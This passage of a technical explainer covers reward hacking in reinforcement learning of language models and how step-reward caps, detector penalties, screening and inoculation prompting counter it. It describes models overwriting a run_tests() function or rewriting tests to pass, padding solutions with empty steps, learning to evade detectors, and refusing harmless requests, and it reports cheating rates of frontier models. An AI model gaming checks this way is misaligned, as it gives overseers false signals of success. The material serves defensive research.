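In practice, a trained network estimates the progress. If it estimates the chance of success at each point and the designer subtracts each estimate from the next, the errors cancel when the rewards are added up over the solution, except those in the first and last estimates. If the network predicts the change directly, its errors may not cancel, and a model could earn 0.02 each time it adds an empty step with a predicted change of +0.02.

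### Scoring the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues avoid adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its weakest step:

min(r₁, r₂, …, r_n).

Adding a step can lower this minimum but never raise it. Padding a solution with extra steps therefore can't increase its value, which stays within the range of a single step's score.

To fit this into ordinary training code, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

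r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step. That step and every step before it then have a return equal to its score, and later steps have a return of zero.

In one example, a wrong solution has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The step scores add up to 2.54, so an ordinary sum rewards the solution. Training on such sums made planning steps more likely and incorrect calculations less likely, which taught the model to plan without solving anything. With the weights at T = 1, the total is −0.14, so training makes every step less likely, especially the first mistake.

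The true minimum in this example is −0.70, so the weights at T = 1 only approximate it. They also allow padding to make the total positive, which would take only four more planning steps with a score of 1. At T = 0.1, it would take about 20 million such steps.

In tests on three models, training on summed scores collapsed at the start. PURE performed about as well as training on correct-answer rewards, with 30 per cent as many training steps. The best model came from adding 10 per cent correct-answer rewards to PURE, and it averaged 53.3 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems.

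Like Clip, taking the minimum of the step rewards can favour short solutions, because leaving out a step never lowers the minimum. This may have contributed to the one-step and zero-step solutions that Cheng and colleagues saw. They countered the one-step case by changing the baseline that training subtracts from each token's return. They also found that rewards for correct answers can fail suddenly, as when training collapsed within five updates because the automatic checker accepted long, highly repetitive solutions as correct.

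### Keeping a repeatable reward small

A designer who wants positive step rewards can make them too small to be worth repeating. Chitra (2025), in *Reasoning without Regret*, derives a limit for an agent that could stay in a rewarding state forever. Staying there earns r/(1 − γ), so reaching the target is better by a margin of more than ε if

r < (1 − γ)(V − ε),

where V is the value of the target. If V is 5, γ is 0.99 and the margin is zero, a repeatable reward has to stay below 0.05. The meaningless steps that scored 0.12 would break this limit.

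The limit is too high when the target is far away, because V is the target's value on arrival. At a distance of 100 steps, discounting reduces that value from 5 to 1.83, and the limit falls to 0.018. The limit shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, which is the usual value for language models. Only the maximum length of a solution then limits how much reward a loop can collect. If a solution can have at most 200 steps, the reward per step has to be below 5/200 = 0.025.

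Chitra uses the limit in Backwards Adaptive Reward Shaping, a method that rescales rewards to lie between this upper limit and a lower one that keeps them distinguishable from noise. The argument is theoretical, and applying it requires an estimate of the best achievable return. Clip doesn't need this estimate because it never makes a step's reward positive.

### Crediting the steps before the first mistake

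Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, replace step scores with a single judgement. A teacher model finds the first mistake in each wrong solution, and training treats the tokens before it more leniently than the rest. If A is GRPO's advantage for a correct solution, the tokens get these advantages:

- A − b in a correct solution,
- λA − b before the first mistake in a wrong solution,
- the usual negative advantage minus b from the mistake onwards.

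The designer chooses λ, and b keeps the average over all tokens at zero.

The teacher is instructed to flag incoherent repetition but never a step that is merely unnecessary or verbose. Padding can therefore lengthen the part before the first mistake, and whether this raises a solution's total advantage depends on λ. Han and colleagues give two upper bounds on λ to guard against padding. If λ is below the average length of correct solutions divided by the maximum length, a correct solution earns a higher total advantage than any wrong one. That ratio was about 0.3 in their training. If λ is at most b/A, a wrong solution gains nothing from a longer valid opening. Since b was about 0.05, this second bound requires λ to be close to zero.

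Suppose A is 1 and b is 0.05. With λ = 1, a wrong solution with 4,000 valid tokens receives a reward of 3,800, while a correct solution of 1,200 tokens receives 1,140. With λ = 0, each valid token in the wrong solution reduces its reward by 0.05.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.7 | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7 | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7 | 1,481 |
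| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0 | 1,959 |

Solutions became much longer only at λ = 1, and even that model was more accurate than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. The two conditions seem stricter than necessary, since λ = 0.5 violates both without producing longer solutions than λ = 0.

Setting λ to zero prevents padding only if b is not negative, and the analysis of length hacking assumes that b is positive. If mistakes come halfway through wrong solutions on average, the formula gives a negative b when correct solutions are less than half as long as wrong ones. Valid tokens in wrong solutions then get a positive advantage, so padding can be rewarded again, although the update as a whole favours shorter solutions.

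A model could write valid steps until it reached the length limit, without finishing the solution or making a mistake for the teacher to find. Han and colleagues therefore treat any solution that reaches the limit as wrong from its first token.

### Process rewards beside pass-or-fail rewards

For tasks with checkable answers, pass-or-fail rewards on the whole output are now the usual choice. Han and colleagues (September 2026) call reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes the standard approach and describe process reward models as prone to reward hacking. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of process reward models as mixed. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on the R1 reasoning model. These are researchers' assessments and do not show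 how many developers use process rewards.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, treats step-level rewards as one of three main types of reward, alongside rewards for whole outputs and for single tokens.

Interest in step-by-step rewards continues partly because pass-or-fail rewards cannot reinforce a success that never occurs in training. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 training steps, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5 per cent never did. For a competition problem, they built a process reward that gives partial credit for five parts of the known solution. If each part counts only once, the total has a fixed maximum and padding earns nothing, but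 the designer has to know the solution in advance.

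## Penalising exploits that a detector catches

A pass-or-fail reward is already capped, so no exploit can earn more than a correct solution, but a model can still pass by cheating. If it replaces the tests on its code with a function that always reports success, it earns the same reward as a model that solved the problem, and on hard problems it earns that reward far more often. Lowering the cap would reduce both rewards equally, so the designer needs a detector that flags suspected exploits and a penalty for whatever it flags.

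Current models often take such shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on cybersecurity tasks at rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent, with 475 runs per model. The institute treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, leaves a ready-made answer where the model can find it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that cheating rates on this test in September 2026 ranged from 48.2 per cent for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.6. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* later reported rates of 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 78 per cent for Grok.

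On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety, announced results from a new public tracker. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the test had 25 scenarios and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8 per cent. These percentages can't be compared with those from other tests, because tests differ in the opportunities to cheat and in what counts as cheating. They also describe finished models, so they don't show how much of the behaviour came from rewards during training.

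### How large the penalty must be

Let honest work have an expected reward of H and an exploit an expected reward of E. The detector flags honest work with probability f, the false-alarm rate, and flags the exploit with probability d, the detection rate. If every flag subtracts P, the expected rewards become H − fP and E − dP. As long as d is greater than f, honest work is the better choice when

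P > (E − H)/(d − f).

In the example with three strategies, the intended strategy (honest work) is worth 9 and the reliable exploit 9.9. If the detector flags 30 per cent of exploits and 10 per cent of honest work, the penalty must exceed 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to make the exploit worth less than honest work. With a penalty of 5, honest work is worth 8.5 and the exploit 8.4.

This detector works even though it misses 70 per cent of exploits, because a larger penalty can make up for the misses as long as the false-alarm rate is lower than the detection rate. The penalty becomes less effective as the two rates approach each other. The table shows what happens as the false-alarm rate rises while the detection rate stays at 30 per cent.

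| Honest work flagged | Penalty must exceed | Value of honest work at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 9 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 8.55 |
| 20% | 9 | 7.2 |
| 25% | 18 | 4.5 |
| 29% | 90 | −17.1 |
| 30% | no penalty works | – |

At a false-alarm rate of 29 per cent, the necessary penalty still puts the exploit behind honest work, but an agent that does nothing and gets 0 beats both. To keep honest work above 0, P has to be smaller than H/f. A penalty can satisfy this limit and the earlier condition together only if

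d/f > E/H.

The detector must therefore flag exploits more often than honest work by a factor greater than the ratio of their rewards, so it must be better on tasks where the exploit's advantage is larger. Here the ratio is only 1.1. On a harder task, where honest work is worth 1 and the exploit still 9.9, the ratio is 9.9, but a detector that flags 30 per cent of exploits and 10 per cent of honest work achieves a factor of only 3. The penalty would have to exceed 44.5 to put honest work ahead of the exploit, and a penalty that large would make honest work worse than doing nothing.

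A designer who uses a penalty may still want a cap. Without one, the jackpot exploit is worth 100, so by the same condition the penalty with this detector would have to exceed 455, and honest work would then be worth less than −36. With a cap of 10, the jackpot exploit is worth almost nothing, and the penalty only has to deter the reliable exploit.

A designer can also limit the harm from false alarms by deducting a share of the reward instead of a fixed amount. Suppose a successful exploit earns 3.5 and an honest failure earns 0, and the detector flags both. A fixed penalty of 2 leaves rewards of 1.5 and −2, so it punishes the honest failure as well as the exploit. An 80 per cent discount leaves 0.7 and 0. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared a fixed deduction with a discount in the training of coding models, applying both through the advantage. The discount worked better, and the paper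 attributes this to the fact that it mostly affects exploits with high rewards and barely changes outputs that earned close to nothing.

### Oversized penalties in a group

The condition on P sets a minimum. Choosing a very large penalty to be safe has a drawback under GRPO's group normalisation, even if the detector never raises a false alarm.

Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one exploit, three honest successes that earn 1 and four honest failures that earn 0. The table shows the advantages for different values of the exploit's reward after the penalty.

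| Exploit's reward | Exploit's advantage | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| −10 | −2.62 | +0.54 | +0.25 |
| −100 | −2.65 | +0.40 | +0.37 |

When the exploit's reward is −100, the group's mean is −12.1 and its standard deviation is 33.2, so right and wrong answers get almost the same positive advantage and training reinforces them almost equally. Wrong answers get a positive advantage when the mean drops below 0, which in this group happens once the exploit's reward falls below −3. Lowering that reward from −10 to −100 adds almost no pressure against the exploit, because its advantage can't fall below −2.65 in a group of eight.

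A false alarm makes matters worse. If the output at −100 was really a fourth correct answer, its advantage falls from +1 to −2.65, while those of the four failures rise from −1 to +0.37. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, does not help either. The successes then get +13.1 and the failures +12.1, so one flagged output strongly reinforces every other output in its group.

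On problems that the model cannot yet solve, the detection rate matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose seven honest attempts earn 0 and the eighth output is an exploit. An exploit that the detector misses has an advantage of +2.65. If the detector catches it and the penalty lowers its reward below 0, even to −0.01, its advantage is −2.65. On average, training discourages the exploit only if the detector catches more than half of such cases. If the penalty only cancels the reward, a caught exploit earns 0 like the other attempts and has no effect on training. Each missed exploit still gets +2.65, so training reinforces the exploit on average unless the detector catches every case.

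### Penalties, screening and inoculation

This last problem arose in an experiment with a small coding model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, compares remedies on the open model Qwen3-4B in two environments. One is a medical conversation in which part of the reward is for flattering agreement with the user. The other is a set of programming problems with a flawed test procedure.

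The programming environment checks each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), which the model can overwrite in its own code. The prompt mentions the function's name but not this flaw. A correct answer earns a reward of 3, and any answer in the right format earns a further 0.5. Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in only 0.09 per cent of its answers, or about once every four training steps at 256 answers per step. These rare attempts were enough for GRPO to make the exploit dominant after 80 to 100 steps. At the end of training, the model used the exploit on 79 per cent of test problems. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the function.

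The researchers tried three remedies, with three training runs for each version:

- A penalty subtracted the correctness reward of 3 from any answer that the detector flagged.
- Screening left flagged answers out of the update altogether.
- Inoculation prompting told the model during training to exploit the flaw, then removed that instruction for testing, in the hope that the model would cheat only when told to.

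With a detector that was always right, exploitation stayed at about 0 per cent under the penalty and 0.9 per cent under screening. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. Some exploitation remained under screening because screening removes an exploit without discouraging it. The model kept overwriting the test function in answers that were otherwise correct, and did so more often as training went on. A penalty discourages both the exploit and whatever usually accompanies it.

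The other four detectors made mistakes. Two were copies of the perfect detector with 10 or 30 per cent of the labels flipped. The third was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fourth was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge. The probe was right about 80 per cent of the time during training, yet with a penalty it held exploitation at 0 per cent in all three runs. The copy with 10 per cent of its labels flipped was 90 per cent accurate but did worse. The model learned the exploit in one of the three penalty runs, and exploitation averaged 15 per cent across them. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a detector will work with a penalty, because it counts missed exploits and false alarms alike. With only three runs per setting, chance could also explain much of the difference.

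A detector with low accuracy can still deter exploits. The judge was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95 per cent of exploits. If exploits were rare in a run, its errors must have been mostly false alarms, on around half of the honest answers. The penalty protected against the exploit, as the condition d > f would suggest, but the model learned much less about programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

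Across all the detectors, penalties limited exploitation more reliably than screening, but screening harmed learning less. Exploitation rose above 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on the programming problems. A likely reason is that GRPO applies a penalty to the whole answer, so a false alarm discourages everything in it, including good code, whereas screening only discards the sample. However, if a detector screens out most of a batch, the few exploits it misses dominate the update.

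The penalty run that failed is a worked example of a penalty that was too small. Its detector caught 90 per cent of exploits. A caught exploit kept its format reward of 0.5 and a missed one earned 3.5, so the average exploit earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. The condition derived above gives nearly the same answer. If the detector also flags 10 per cent of honest wrong answers, the penalty has to exceed 3/(0.9 − 0.1) = 3.75. The researchers suggested the larger penalty without testing it, and warned that it would also make each false alarm more harmful.

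Inoculation prompting needs no detector, but its results varied widely. In some runs the model cheated little once the instruction was removed, while in others it cheated almost as much as with no remedy. The prompt that best prevented cheating also hurt performance the most.

These results all depend on the detector continuing to work while the model trains against it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models sometimes learn to avoid detection rather than stop exploiting.

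### Penalising exploits or removing the examples

A designer can avoid detection errors in an environment simple enough to check exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses such an environment, based on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and one with the test, and may edit both. It earns a reward of 1 if the test passes, which it can achieve by solving the original problem, changing the target or rewriting the test. The researchers separately check every answer against the original problem, so they know the true success rate.

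Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had used a common filter, keeping only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating. Those examples, fewer than 200, were enough to prime several models to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible, cheated on more than 96 per cent of problems after reinforcement learning, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same examples.

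In tests on the Qwen model, a flat penalty p left a detected exploit with a reward of 1 − p. Values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20 per cent, and larger penalties worked better. The true success rate kept improving.

These penalties worked even though the largest leaves an exploit with a reward of 0.25, more than an honest failure earns. Even with the largest penalty, cheating has the higher expected reward on problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time. But GRPO makes an exploit less likely whenever it earns less than its group's average. In a group with five correct answers, two failures and one exploit, a penalty of p = 0.75 gives an average of 0.66, and the exploit earns 0.25, well below it. With p = 0.25, the average is 0.72 and the exploit earns 0.75, slightly above it. This would explain why larger penalties did better, and it suggests that a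 mild penalty works best once the model can do most of the task.

Warnings in the prompt against tampering with the tests also stopped most of the cheating, and faster. But the stricter warning drove the true success rate to zero, and the milder one left it near 40 per cent. Inoculation prompting lowered the true success rate early in training, but it partly recovered later.

Removing the bad examples before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave a true success rate of about 78 per cent, higher than any other remedy. This filter requires an exact check of each example, but only once, whereas a penalty needs a detector throughout training. In this environment, though, comparing the files before and after is enough to detect tampering. Khalifa and colleagues recommend the filter where an exact check is feasible and the penalty elsewhere. A filter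 would not have helped with the two models that discovered cheating by themselves.

The penalty's effect carried over to other programming tests. As the penalty grew, the share of passing solutions that a monitor judged to be cheating fell from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and from 14 to 3 per cent on a set from LeetCode. The penalty in the game relied on essentially perfect detection of one obvious kind of tampering, so the experiment gives little indication of how well a flat penalty would work if false alarms were frequent.

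### Writing new penalties during training

In both of these environments, the researchers knew about the exploit in advance. But when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, nobody can list beforehand what that model will overrate. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, propose Dynalize, a method that builds this list during training.

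Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses together with their reward-model scores, and looks for undesirable habits in the ones that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time, written as a short description of the habit. A smaller language model then judges every new response against all the active penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5:

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of penalties matched).

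A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, in clinical counselling and creative writing. They trained for 200 steps and measured quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

| Training reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, final | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, final |
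|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising as response quality fell. Dynalize ended with lower reward-model scores but better responses. Its peak quality was also higher, so stopping the ordinary run at its best point would not have matched it. In these results, the same model wrote the penalties and graded MindEval, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other graders also ranked it first.

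The habits were mostly harmless in a single response but became a fault when repeated across many. Without penalties, about 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The "Okay" openings also spread under Dynalize until a penalty covered them. At the end of training, the average counselling reply matched more than four of the discovered habits under ordinary training and fewer than two under Dynalize.

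The most common habits never disappeared completely, possibly because the penalty was too small to deter them. Under the size condition, a penalty P deters only exploits that gain less than P(d − f). If the judge flagged a habit in 90 per cent of the replies that had it (d) and in 10 per cent of those that did not (f), a penalty of 0.5 would deter habits that add less than 0.4 to the reward-model score. A habit that added more would still raise the average reward. Dynalize does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty's size relative to the scores matters throughout training.

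As an alternative, Baldo and colleagues tried repairing the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons that trained it to score replies higher when they lacked the discovered habits, then trained a new policy with it. Quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing, and the new policy's habits were mostly different ones. This supports continuing to look for exploits during training, but Dynalize can only react to habits that have already appeared in several responses. Judging every response also adds computation to training.

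### Subtracting the exploited part of a reward

A penalty can also correct a model after training has finished. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare responses from a language model that has learned to exploit its reward model with responses from the same model before it learned to do so. They use this comparison to train a network to reconstruct the reward that would explain the change. They then split the reconstructed reward into a sum of separate features and look for those with unusually large contributions on known examples of hacking. In one case, these features corresponded to wordiness, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists.

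Several repairs follow from this split. The one that most resembles a detector penalty retrains the model on

clean part of the reward − η × hacked part,

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The flag here is a matter of degree, so a response that relies heavily on the suspect features loses more than one that shows only a trace of them.

One test used a known reward as the true measure of quality and measured the remaining hacking by the gap between the proxy reward and the true one. In another test, the model had learned to refuse harmless requests.

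| Method | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4 |
| Reward clipping | 3.72 | 1.48 | 19.5 |
| Subtracting the hacked part | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2 |

The model trained with the subtraction also refused slightly more of the truly harmful requests than the ordinary model, 91.2 per cent against 89.8. Clipping helped much less, as expected when most exploits fall below the limit. But the subtraction had an advantage in this comparison because it used labelled examples of hacking and clipping did not. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 examples are enough, but the designer must already know what the hacking looks like to collect them.
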